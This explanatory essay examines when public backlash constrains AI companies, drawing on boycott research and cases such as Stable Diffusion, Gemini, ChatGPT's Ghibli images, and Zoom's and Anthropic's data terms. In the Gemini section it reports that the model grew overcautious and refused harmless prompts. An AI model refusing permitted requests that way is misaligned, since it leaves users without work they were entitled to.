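# How public backlash shapes what AI companies release

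## What backlash is and how it can constrain a company

On 7 July 2026, Meta launched an AI image generator called Muse Image, with a feature that let people make pictures from other users' public Instagram accounts. Meta withdrew the feature three days later, after complaints from users and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026).

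Backlash is a widespread, public and hostile reaction to something a company has released, announced or signed. Unlike regulators and judges, an angry public cannot fine a company or order it to stop, so backlash works only if the people running the company decide that giving way will do them less harm than carrying on. Lawsuits and investigations often follow an outcry, sometimes within days, and it can then be hard to tell which of these the company was responding to.

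Backlash constrains a company when it makes the company act differently than it otherwise would have. A concession is any change in the direction critics asked for, even a partial one. A company can make a concession without being constrained, because it may have planned the same change anyway. A concession's durability is how long it lasts before the company reverses it, someone finds a way around it, or it stops mattering.

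Scholars studied this sort of pressure long before chatbots. In *Private Politics*, the economist David Baron (2003) named it "private politics", meaning conflict that people settle "without reliance on the law or government". *Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) describes how Greenpeace campaigned in the summer of 2000 to rid drinks machines of hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that contribute to global warming. Instead of lobbying the Australian government or the US Congress, Greenpeace targeted Coca-Cola, a sponsor of that year's Sydney Olympics, with a poster of the company's polar bears sitting on melting ice. Coca-Cola promised to stop using the gases by the 2004 Athens games.

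Dissatisfied people can leave or complain in the hope of changing something, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. He left it unclear when people would choose voice. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2016) modeled the choice mathematically in *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* and concluded that voice is more likely in concentrated markets, where a few firms hold most of the business. The market for leading AI models looks much like that. But many people who object to AI products are not customers. An illustrator whose pictures went into a training set, or an actor whose face appears in someone else's video, may have no subscription to cancel. They have only voice, unless they can persuade paying users to leave on their behalf.

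### How outrage reaches a release decision

In Baron's account of the Brent Spar affair, Shell came under pressure from activists, workers' representatives, customers and public officials. Shell UK planned to sink the Brent Spar, an oil storage facility weighing about 14,500 tons, in the North Sea. On 30 April 1995 fourteen Greenpeace activists landed on it with nine journalists, and German television covered the three-week occupation at length. On 22 May the workers' representatives on Shell Germany's supervisory board expressed "concern and outrage" at the plan. In June sales at German Shell stations dropped by 20 to 30 percent, and in some areas by 40. The mayor of Leipzig banned Shell petrol from city vehicles, and on 19 June the German economics minister announced that his ministry would join the boycott. Shell UK gave up the plan that month.

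Lost customers are the most obvious of these pressures. Baron notes that consumer brands are easy targets, especially when customers can easily switch to a competitor, as with petrol. Chatbots seem to fit this description fairly well, since a user can open an account with a rival in minutes, though someone with months of saved conversations may hesitate.

Backlash can also hurt a company indirectly, by damaging its reputation. In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University, distinguishes market disruption from mediated disruption. Market disruption makes it harder for a company to gain or use resources such as revenue and capital, while mediated disruption occurs when news coverage ties the company's name to a problem that people had ignored. King points out that a company needs a good image to keep its employees,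 distributors and suppliers, and to protect itself from regulation. Bad coverage can therefore hurt a company even if it loses no customers. Investors may start to doubt its future profits, and partners may not want to be named in the coverage.

Employees may matter more for an AI developer than they did for Shell. Experienced researchers are scarce and rival laboratories want to hire them, so a protest letter from staff is also an implied threat to leave.

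Backlash can also hurt a company's standing with politicians. McDonnell et al. studied American companies and found that after a boycott, politicians returned a larger share of the targeted firm's campaign contributions. The firm also received fewer invitations to appear before Congress and fewer government contracts. An AI company that hopes to influence legislation or sell models to government agencies therefore has reason to worry about backlash even when its consumer business is healthy.

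Executives have to weigh all this against the product's value to the company and the cost of a retreat. Shell's retreat meant finding a way to dismantle an enormous steel structure on land. The operator of an online image generator can usually disable one feature and leave the rest running, which probably helps explain how an AI company can reverse itself in three days. The company can restore the feature just as easily once public attention fades.

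### When companies give in

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) is the best-known attempt to measure how often such pressure succeeds. King studied boycotts of American corporations reported in major national newspapers between 1990 and 2005 to find what distinguished the companies that conceded from those that did not. Of 144 companies, 53 (a little over a third) gave in to the boycotters' demands, according to a summary by Northwestern's Kellogg School of Management that appears in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*.

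Companies conceded more often when a boycott drew heavy media attention, and this effect was stronger when the company's reputation had already declined, as King had predicted. He had also expected a recent fall in sales to make companies more likely to concede, but it made no statistically significant difference. King concluded that managers worry more about their company's reputation than its revenue, and that a boycott may not need to reduce sales to work.

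Baron describes a case that fits this pattern, in which the company withstood a boycott threat. In 1982 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson threatened the brewer Anheuser-Busch with a national boycott unless it directed 15 percent of its bank deposits, wholesalerships and purchasing to Black-owned businesses. The company already had good relations with Black leaders in its home city of St. Louis, $10 million on deposit in minority-owned banks and two Black board members. It sent one of those board members, its vice president for corporate affairs, to hold press conferences in the cities where Jackson was speaking. Jackson backed down after a meeting with the chairman in September 1983.

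King's 2011 study asked what makes a boycott disruptive in the first place. It covered 133 boycotts from the same years, with 177 targeted companies in the main analysis. To measure the financial damage, he estimated how each company's shares normally moved with the stock market, using the 239 days before the event, and compared that prediction with what happened:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

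α is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share tends to follow the market. King added up the abnormal returns for the day of the announcement and the day after, and excluded cases where other big news, such as an earnings report, came out on those days. The Kellogg School of Management reported that the average share price dropped by half a percent after the announcement, or $500 million for a company worth $100 billion, and by 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage.

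A two-day fall in the share price does not show lasting harm, and an essay in Fortune (2017) concluded that researchers had found little evidence of significant and lasting economic costs from boycotts. The essay added that organisers usually want to make the public aware of a practice they consider unethical, and that hurting the firm's profits is rarely their main aim.

King also found that celebrity endorsements, public demonstrations and the backing of a formal organisation brought a boycott more coverage, but none of them affected the share price. Boycotts of large companies drew more coverage and hurt the share price more. Companies ranked highly in *Fortune* magazine's list of admired firms suffered less with investors at first but attracted more press attention. This fits slightly awkwardly with the 2008 result. It seems that a good reputation attracts reporters, but that a company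 is more likely to give in to press coverage if its reputation has recently been damaged.

King's data include only boycotts that a national newspaper mentioned, so the share of all boycotts that succeed is probably well below a third. Coverage may help a boycott succeed, but success may also bring coverage, since reporters have more reason to write about a campaign that is already hurting its target. The cases also end in 2005, before social media allowed an outcry to form within hours without an organiser or agreed demands.

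In a newer study, the accounting researcher Danye Wang tracked store visits and card payments at more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020. She found that consumer campaigns rarely succeed, because shopping habits are hard to change, and that stockholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power over a company, according to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017), King likewise said that the typical boycott has little effect on sales revenue, and that even people who publicly denounce a company may keep buying from it. He also wondered whether boycotts had become so common that each one got less attention, in which case a company might do better to wait.

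Counting public campaigns can understate their influence, though. Baron suspects that most boycotts fail and that people remember the ones that worked, but he compares boycotts to the presidential veto. Presidents veto few bills, partly because Congress rewrites bills to avoid a veto, and many firms likewise change their policies before anybody targets them. If an AI company drops a planned feature because its staff remember what happened to a competitor, the public will probably never hear of it, so nobody knows how much backlash changes beyond the reversals that companies make in public.

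### Reputation and legitimacy

When people say that a company had no right to do something, they are questioning what sociologists call its legitimacy. Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, quote the standard definition, from the sociologist Mark Suchman in 1995: a "generalized perception or assumption" that what an entity does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the standards of "some socially constructed system of norms, values, beliefs, and definitions". They advise dropping "desirable" because it blurs legitimacy with reputation. Reputation is how favourably people see an organisation, while legitimacy concerns whether its conduct is acceptable. Somebody might think that an image generator is the best on the market and still believe that its maker should have asked the artists first.

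*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three forms of legitimacy. An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy when people accept it because they get something out of it, moral legitimacy when they judge that it is doing right, and cognitive legitimacy when it is so familiar that nobody thinks to question it. Banks and supermarkets have plenty of cognitive legitimacy. AI developers have had little time to acquire it, and their products keep moving into areas where the norms are unsettled, such as the use of a stranger's face.

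Deephouse and colleagues explain that legitimacy matters to a company because most people and organisations will deal only with those they regard as legitimate, and some avoid any whose legitimacy is in dispute. An organisation that people accept can do largely as it likes, while one whose legitimacy is disputed has less freedom and is watched closely. A company seldom loses its legitimacy over a single outcry, but the outcry can start people arguing about something they had taken for granted, and the audience for the company's next release is then less trusting.

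### How to judge a case

When an AI company gives way to backlash, it often changes a default or a technical limit without changing the underlying model. An opt-in default lets a company use a person's work or likeness (the face, body or voice by which others can recognise them) only after that person agrees, while an opt-out default lets it do so unless the person objects. The difference has a large effect because most people never open the relevant settings page. The Straits Times called the Instagram feature "an automatic opt-in", but by these definitions it was opt-out, and SAG-AFTRA was demanding a real opt-in.

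A guardrail is a technical limit that stops a model from producing certain outputs, such as a refusal to answer a request or a filter that checks finished images before the user sees them. Companies can tighten or loosen guardrails without announcing it, so outsiders often learn of a change only when users notice that an old request no longer works. Developers sometimes document guardrails better in a system card, the safety report they publish on a model, usually around its release. A system card can show which risks the developer had already tested for and which limits it had chosen. If a restriction appears there before anyone has complained, later complaints did not cause it.

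To judge whether backlash constrained a company, it helps to ask what the company released, announced or signed; who objected; what changed and how fast; how long the change lasted; and what else could explain it. Each answer affects how strong the evidence is. For instance, customers can hurt a company in ways that outsiders cannot, and a concession that lasts two weeks is weak evidence of constraint, even if the company publicized it widely.

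The hardest part is finding out what else could explain a change, because outrage, legal risk, cost and falling demand often arrive together. Lawyers may already have warned about a feature that angers people, and it may also use a lot of computing power and have few users after the first week. Withdrawing it deals with all these problems at once, and the company can choose which of them to mention. Meta's statement that "we've heard the feedback" is good evidence of how Meta wanted the decision to look, but much weaker evidence of why Meta made it. McDonnell and King describe how companies under attack protect their image by publicising their good works to dilute activists' accusations.

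The law can also influence a company before anyone goes to court. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Egorov and Harstad, uses game theory to model a firm, a group of activists and a regulator. In the model, when a regulator is present, the firm restrains itself to avoid public rules, and the activists boycott to make those rules more likely. Public anger and legal risk are then hardly separate causes, because the firm fears the anger partly for the regulation that may follow.

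The order of events can help show whether an outcry caused a company to retreat. If the company retreats within days, before any regulator has written to it, the outcry is the most likely trigger, although the company's lawyers may have read the same complaints and expected a lawsuit. If a competitor offers a similar feature under the same laws, attracts little attention and keeps the feature running, that also suggests the outcry was the cause, provided that the two companies had similar costs and demand, which outsiders can seldom check.

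## Image generators: artists' styles and pictures of people

An image generator turns a written description, or prompt, into a picture. It often upsets people who don't use it. An illustrator may want it to stop imitating her style, but its users may complain when it does. Stability AI, the British start-up behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, heard from both groups within a few months of Stable Diffusion's first release.

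### Stable Diffusion and Greg Rutkowski

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 and let anyone download it for free. Users soon noticed that their pictures looked better if they added to their prompts the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish artist who paints dragons and wizards for games such as Dungeons & Dragons. The website Lexica, which tracked over 10 million of the program's images and prompts, had counted his name about 93,000 times by mid-September, according to MIT Technology Review's *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022). Michelangelo, Picasso and Leonardo da Vinci each appeared in about 2,000 prompts or fewer.

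Rutkowski's name became popular in prompts partly by accident. He had posted many good-quality pictures online with English descriptions, which help blind people who use screen readers. The descriptions also made the pictures easy to collect and gave a model words to learn from with each one. An earlier generator, Disco Diffusion, had also offered his name as an example prompt.

At first Rutkowski thought this might bring him new audiences. But after only a month, he searched for his name and found pictures labeled with it that he had never painted. He expected that in a year he would struggle to find his own work online. He did not blame the users, for whom it was "a cool experiment", but to him and many other artists it was starting to look like "a threat to our careers". Stability AI offered these artists little help. Its chief technology officer suggested that they write to LAION, the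 German nonprofit that had assembled the training pictures. One painter's wife said Stability AI had never answered her request to remove his work.

In late November Stability AI released version 2.0, and prompts with Rutkowski's name stopped producing images in his style. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022) reported that users complained on Reddit that the company had "nerfed the model", and that one asked, "What did you do to Greg". The artists seemed to have won. Harrison Dupré later wrote in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System* that Stability AI had responded to Rutkowski's concerns by weakening the imitation of specific artists.

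Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, denied it, telling The Verge, "There has been no specific filtering of artists here." He attributed the change to a new text encoder, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*.

A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, which guide the generator as it turns random noise into a picture step by step. An artist's name therefore has an effect only if the encoder turns it into numbers that the generator has learned to connect with a certain look. Version 1 used CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI had trained on pictures and captions it did not disclose. Version 2.0 used OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on public data. "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," Mostaque wrote. Rutkowski's paintings could therefore still be among the training pictures even though typing his name no longer produced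 his style. The developer Simon Willison gave the same explanation in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the Importance of Negative Prompts for Good Results*. Stability AI's announcement, *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, presented the encoder as an improvement in image quality and did not mention artists.

*Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that represents a picture's style as a list of numbers. For each of 96 artists, the researchers averaged the numbers for the artist's real paintings, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 (a quick update of 2.0) for a painting in that style, and measured how close the result came. They suggested that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and one above 0.8 means it is clearly present. Rutkowski scored low, although version 1.4 had captured his style. The researchers took this as a sign that Stability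 AI had removed his work from the training data, as press reports had claimed. But the score would also be low if the model's text encoder did not recognize his name, so it cannot establish whether his work was removed.

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) studied how many training pictures a model needs before it can imitate a style. They estimated the number of training pictures for each of 400 modern art styles, generated 1,000 pictures per style, and looked for the count at which the resemblance to the originals suddenly jumped. That threshold was 198 pictures for versions 1.1 and 1.5, and 241 for version 2.1. For classical styles it rose from 112 to 185. The researchers suspect that the change of encoder raised the threshold, partly because the equivalent figure for politicians' faces hardly changed across five releases of version 1.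 Version 2.1 also had a larger training set, so the encoder may not be the only cause. Still, the result suggests that a model can get somewhat worse at imitating artists even if nobody removes their work from the training data.

None of this shows why Stability AI switched encoders. Mostaque said he wanted to know what was in the data, and that this might later let the company offer artists an opt-out. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* argued that the company was probably trying to avoid lawsuits. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, considered this a reasonable assumption and added that Mostaque was reportedly less keen to discuss it. A company that feared lawsuits might well prefer an encoder with fewer artists in it. However, Somepalli and colleagues found that Midjourney, a rival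 whose users had also typed Rutkowski's name thousands of times, continued to imitate him, so the artists' anger had evidently not been enough to make it stop.

Version 2.0 moved in the direction the artists wanted, but quite possibly as a side effect, so it is poor evidence that they constrained anybody. A clearer example comes from the same month, when DeviantArt, an online art community, launched a generator with settings that put members' art into outside training datasets by default. Meyer reports that DeviantArt reversed this the same day, after an outcry from members.

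Stability AI did openly give way to users who wanted fewer restrictions. It had filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2.0. Mostaque argued that a model anyone can download must not be able to produce both children and pornography. The filter also removed many harmless pictures of people. On 7 December, about two weeks after releasing version 2.0, the company announced in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters." It promised that many old prompts would work again and said the new version was much better at art styles. The change did not restore the model's ability to imitate Rutkowski's style, since the low score that Somepalli and colleagues measured was for version 2.1.

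Users restored the ability to imitate Rutkowski themselves. Mostaque had compared the model to a pizza base, to which people could add their own toppings by fine-tuning, or training it a little further on a small set of pictures. The thresholds of roughly 200 pictures that Verma and colleagues found apply to the original training, while fine-tuning methods such as DreamBooth aim to work with very few. In 2023 a developer known as Lykon shared a small add-on that imitated Rutkowski on the website CivitAI. Harrison Dupré reports that Lykon wrote, "This isn't perfect but it's close enough," and offered to take it down if Rutkowski asked. Anyone who had downloaded version 1.5 could also keep using it. A company can't really remove abilities from a model once people have downloaded it, so even a sincere concession to the artists would probably not have lasted.

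### Gemini's pictures of people

Google controlled its image generator completely, because people could use it only through Google's own chatbot, Gemini. Google added the feature in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complaining that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024).

The pictures came out of an attempt to fix a real problem. Image generators tend to reproduce imbalances in the pictures they learn from. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reported that by default the generator mostly drew people who looked white, female and young. OpenAI therefore had ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts before passing them on. A request for "a portrait of a veterinarian" might become a longer one specifying the vet's ethnicity. OpenAI admitted that rewriting could change the meaning of a prompt or add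 people who did not belong there. In one example, the rewrite of a prompt about a kingdom of potatoes with tiny potato kings placed a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled young white woman among the potato citizens.

Google had also tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports Google's explanation that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". A system that adds variety whenever a prompt doesn't mention race will treat a request for a Viking like a request for a doctor, even though someone who asks for a Viking has a fairly definite sort of person in mind and someone who asks for a doctor has left race open. Google also said that the model had, over time, become "way more cautious" than intended and had begun to refuse harmless prompts, which would account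 for at least some of the refusals to draw white people.

The protest came mainly from social media users who accused Gemini of anti-white bias, according to Value the Markets' *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity*. Conservative media also took up the complaint, and Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described the pictures as often downplaying or ignoring white people. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* noted that some critics blamed Google's internal culture, while others saw a well-meant mistake. Google did not dispute that the pictures contained historical errors, but it rejected the accusation about its motives.

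Google stopped Gemini from drawing people on 22 February 2024, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*. The next day, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) apologised in a company blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that the feature had "missed the mark" and that some of the images were "inaccurate or even offensive", but denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to create pictures of any group.

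The pause lasted about six months. In late August 2024, Google announced that Gemini would again generate pictures of people, using a newer model, Imagen 3, and starting with paying subscribers who used it in English. Google still prohibited photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals and any depiction of minors.

The industry kept pursuing variety in its pictures of people after the outcry. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the generator that replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, reports that the share of white people in pictures of individuals fell from 90 percent to 67, and treats this as progress. OpenAI also tested for what it called ahistorical bias, using prompts such as "The founding fathers", for which only one kind of picture is right. The new generator produced the expected attributes 97 percent of the time, against 92 percent for DALL·E 3. OpenAI may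 have added the test after seeing what happened to Google. That would be an example of Baron's point that firms change their practices before anyone targets them, although the potato citizens had already given OpenAI its own reason to test for this.

### ChatGPT and the Ghibli style

OpenAI launched the new generator on 25 March 2025. By the next day, people were turning family photographs and internet memes into images in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Spirited Away*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replaced his profile picture with a Ghibli-style portrait of himself.

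Demand was so heavy that Altman delayed the launch for free users that evening, and the next day OpenAI announced limits even for paying customers because "our GPUs are melting", according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new image generator blurs copyright lines*. OpenAI said in April that more than 130 million people had made over 700 million pictures in the first week, a count that includes every style. The company restricted the generator at the height of the controversy, but it did so to save computing power.

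Many artists were furious. Karla Ortiz, a San Francisco illustrator who had found her work in Stable Diffusion's training data in 2022, was suing the makers of other image generators. She told the Associated Press that OpenAI was using Ghibli's "branding, their name, their work, their reputation" to promote its products, and called this exploitation (O'Brien and Parvini (2025), in *Inside the history of ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images*).

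People who shared her view also circulated a remark by Hayao Miyazaki, Ghibli's co-founder, who had called AI animation "an insult to life itself" in 2016. He had just watched a demonstration of a writhing body that dragged itself along by its head. The presenter said AI could come up with grotesque movements beyond human imagination, which might suit a zombie. Miyazaki replied that he had a disabled friend whose stiff arm makes even a high five difficult, and that, thinking of him, he could not find the animation interesting. He said whoever had made it had "no idea what pain is". He was objecting to the animation's cruelty and did not mention software that copies an artist's style. He did add that he would never want to use the technology in his own work, so he would probably have disliked the Ghibli pictures, but two days after the launch neither he nor his studio had commented on them.

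OpenAI told critics that ChatGPT would refuse to imitate "individual living artists" but that the company did "permit broader studio styles", which fans had used for "truly delightful and inspired" creations. Under this rule a user could not ask for Miyazaki's style but could ask for his studio's, a rather odd distinction given that the Ghibli look is largely his work. Users could also ask for the styles of dead artists, and the Axios reporter tried Van Gogh, Keith Haring and LeRoy Neiman.

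The refusal predates the protest over the Ghibli pictures. OpenAI published the addendum on launch day, before the pictures had spread, and described the refusal there as a response to concerns in "the creative community". It had written nearly the same words a year and a half earlier, in the October 2023 DALL·E 3 card, which said that OpenAI had added a refusal for the styles of living artists and would keep a blocklist of their names. As evidence of the artists' concerns, OpenAI cited a *New York Times* article from February 2023. If OpenAI's account is right, the artists who protested in 2022 and early 2023 may have got more out of OpenAI than they ever got out of Stability AI. But the rule they got was about names, and it was narrow enough to allow a whole studio's style.

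OpenAI also briefly appeared to have given in on the Ghibli style, when some users received a warning that ChatGPT could not produce it for copyright reasons. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had disabled the style, but corrected the story in *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* after some requests in its own tests failed and others went through. The site suggested that the warnings were a quirk of the language model. Axios similarly found that ChatGPT refused to draw *The Simpsons* once but otherwise complied. Users can easily mistake such refusals for a new policy.

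OpenAI was loosening its rules that week. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, explained why in her newsletter (Reservoir Samples' *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*). She wrote that the company was moving from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach that aimed to prevent real-world harm. She argued that staff at AI companies should not decide what other people may create. In her view, they dwell too easily on the worst case, undervalue everyday pleasures such as a good meme, and seldom consider what is lost when a model refuses.

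Jang gave public figures as an example. DALL·E 3 had tried to block all pictures of them, whereas the new generator would draw adult public figures unless they opted out. She also mentioned requests such as "make this person heavier", which the model had been refusing as if being heavier were offensive. Her essay does not discuss artists' styles, and it is not obvious how her test would apply to them. Artists fear a gradual loss of income and recognition, which no single picture causes. By the essay's logic, the refusal to imitate living artists' styles was an exception, a broad rule that OpenAI kept while dropping others.

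It is hard to tell from OpenAI's documents whether the company still has the rule. Neither its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, mentions artists' styles. Both concentrate on dangers such as sexual deepfakes and biological misuse. OpenAI may have dropped the rule, or it may have kept it and seen no need to describe it again, since it says that each version's safeguards build on the previous version's.

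### Why Google stopped and OpenAI carried on

Google had never wanted its image generator to produce Black Nazi soldiers, so it had no reason to defend the pictures, and its own engineers would have recognised the fault. The pause is therefore somewhat weaker evidence that backlash constrained Google than it seems. Google would presumably have corrected the errors anyway, though the outcry probably changed the speed and scale of its response. Without the outcry, Google might have repaired the feature quietly while people went on using it.

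OpenAI's generator was doing what OpenAI and its users wanted. The artists called it exploitation, but OpenAI would not have lost revenue if they had left, and the customers who did provide its revenue were eager to use the generator. At least some of the people who complained about Gemini were users who had asked for a picture and received the wrong one or none. Stability AI's users were in a similar position in 2022, and they got a looser filter within two weeks.

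The Ghibli pictures drew the kind of heavy media attention that King linked to concessions, but much of it was affectionate, and stories about the artists' objections also showed readers how charming the pictures were. Gemini's mistakes had no such appeal, and the accusation of bias was especially awkward for Google because its search business depends on people of all political views trusting its results.

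Google also had much less to lose than OpenAI. It gave up one part of a three-week-old feature and kept the rest of Gemini running. OpenAI would have had to block the most popular use of a product that was attracting more customers than the company could serve.

OpenAI had little legal reason to hurry. The lawyer Josh Weigensberg told O'Brien and Parvini that copyright generally does not protect a style, but he warned that a generated picture might reproduce specific elements of a film, and that training on Ghibli's work without a licence would raise a separate question. OpenAI did not answer when the reporters asked whether it had a licence. The studio was best placed to press the point but stayed silent, so the argument was left to artists who did not own the films. When OpenAI's video app Sora 2 began producing copyrighted characters later in 2025, their owners complained themselves, and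 OpenAI changed its policy within days.

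## Data deals and the use of people's work for training

The illustrators who objected to Stable Diffusion had no contract with Stability AI, but most other people whose material might train a model have a contract with someone, usually the website or program that holds their files. Few of them have read it. These contracts have led to two kinds of dispute. In one, a company changes its terms of service in a way that seems to let it train AI on whatever its customers upload. In the other, a platform or publisher sells an AI developer the material that people gave it years ago. Companies have tended to revise disputed terms within days or weeks, while the best-known sales have gone ahead.

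### Zoom, Adobe and WeTransfer

The video-meeting company Zoom added a clause on machine learning to its terms around 31 March 2023, according to Truth or Fiction's *Zoom Privacy Policy Terms of Service and AI*, but outrage among its customers began only after a tweet on 6 August. The blog FunnyMonkey quoted the clause at length.

The next day Zoom promised not to train AI on customers' audio, video or chats without their consent. But an account's owner or administrator decided whether to switch on Zoom's AI features, and the other people in a meeting only saw a notice. On 11 August, Zoom (2023) announced that it did not train its own or anyone else's models on customers' communications, even with their consent, and that it had changed the notices inside the product as well as the terms. CIO Dive (2023) reported that Zoom kept the right to access content to run the service and for legal,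 security and safety reasons.

Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, faced a similar backlash in June 2024. GZERO Media's *AI is changing the fine print on your favorite services* reports that Adobe had told customers it might access their work by automated and manual methods, by which it meant its checks for illegal content. Customers also found a sweeping copyright licence in the terms (included in Malwarebytes' *Adobe clarifies Terms of Service change*, 2024) and suspected that Adobe wanted their work for its AI models.

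Adobe first published a comparison of the old and new wording. Thacker (2024) reports that the complaints continued, and that four days later Adobe said it would rewrite the terms and should have modernised them sooner. In the new version, published on 18 June, Adobe promised not to train AI on customers' work (No Film School, *Here’s Adobe’s Updated Terms of Service and Stance on AI*, 2024). The promise doesn't cover pictures that people submit to Adobe's stock library. Scott Belsky, Adobe's chief strategy officer, said in Axios' *Adobe codifies pledge not to train AI on customer data* (2024) that the company had never planned to train on customers' work. He said it needed access for tasks such as making thumbnails and keeping child sexual abuse material off its servers.

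WeTransfer, a service for sending large files, had a similar experience in July 2025. Heise's *Wetransfer wanted to grab rights to all files* prints three versions of its licence. The oldest already let WeTransfer distribute, edit and prepare derivative works from customers' files, so customers had already agreed to much of what now alarmed them. The July version added machine learning to the permitted uses. WeTransfer withdrew that version in mid-July, before it applied to existing customers, and said it had considered an AI filter for harmful content but had never used one.

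| Company | Disputed wording | Wording after the protest | Change in practice | Quoted or reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | Use of content for "machine learning, artificial intelligence, training, testing" | No use of customer content to train Zoom's or third parties' AI models | Zoom changed its in-product notices | FunnyMonkey, CIO Dive |
| Adobe | A licence to "use, reproduce, publicly display, distribute, modify" content | Adobe "will not use your Local or Cloud Content to train generative AI" | None, by Adobe's account | Malwarebytes, No Film School |
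| WeTransfer | Use to improve "machine learning models that enhance our content moderation process" | Use for "operating, developing, and improving the service" | None, by WeTransfer's account | Heise |

Zoom probably gave up the most, since a company that talks about asking for consent to train presumably means to train on the content of users who agree. Adobe and WeTransfer gave up something they say they were not doing, a claim outsiders can hardly check. The Guardian's *WeTransfer says user content will not be used to train AI* (2025) quotes a WeTransfer spokesperson saying there was "no change in how WeTransfer handles your content in practice".

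WeTransfer removed the mention of machine learning from its licence, along with the passages about distributing and editing files and about passing the licence on to others. The resulting clause is shorter than either earlier version. But Adobe's customers got more on AI training, because they have a written promise that they could try to enforce, while WeTransfer left training out of its terms and gave its assurance separately. As Heise points out, companies can interpret "improving the service" in many ways. Companies can also drop any of these promises the next time they revise their terms, and customers may take a long time to notice, as Zoom's did.

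The protests changed how companies word their terms of use. Bloomberg Government's *Privacy, AI Fears Jolt Companies to Rewrite Legal Terms of Use* (2025) describes lawyers working with communications and marketing staff to test the wording before release, and Adobe now adds plain summaries of what has changed. Baron's point that companies adjust before anyone targets them applies here too, though they mostly adjust the explanation. The file-sharing company Dropbox had faced a similar outcry in December 2023 over training it wasn't doing. BBC News' *WeTransfer says files not used to train AI after backlash* cites The Register's comment at the time that such a strong reaction to a false claim showed how little people trusted technology companies.

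In at least one smaller case, a company made a real concession. Optery, a service that deletes people's personal data from the internet, had turned on the transfer of customers' data to OpenAI by default. A privacy forum stopped recommending it, and Optery made the transfer opt-in over a weekend, according to 404 Media's *Privacy Service Optery Faces Backlash After Plan to Send OpenAI User Data*. Optery sells privacy, so losing that recommendation could seriously hurt its business.

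### Anthropic and Meta want the data

Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, changed its terms so that it could train on more of its customers' material. Until August 2025 it trained on people's chats only if they had opted in. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reported that it would now use them unless people opted out. The new policy covered the free and paid consumer plans, including programming sessions in Claude Code, but exempted businesses, governments and schools on commercial terms. Anthropic said in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that the data would make its models more capable and better at detecting abuse.

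Anthropic presented this as a choice, and existing users did have to pick a setting before they could keep using Claude. But training was the default, as a law firm warned its clients in Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), which also gave 28 September as the deadline for choosing. Anthropic later moved the deadline to 8 October. Users who allowed training also agreed to let Anthropic keep new and resumed chats for five years, compared with 30 days for those who refused.

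According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, even when a user refuses to let the company train on their chats, it may still use conversations that it flags for safety review, including to train models for the team that enforces its rules. If the user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, Anthropic also stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Anthropic does not train on incognito chats, whatever the user's setting, and deleting a chat keeps it out of future training.

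Anthropic kept the policy. Wheeler notes that other major AI providers already trained on an opt-out basis, so an annoyed customer might not have found better terms elsewhere. The policy did not affect the customers with the most bargaining power, businesses with confidential material and large budgets. Zoom's corporate customers with their own contracts had likewise been unaffected in 2023.

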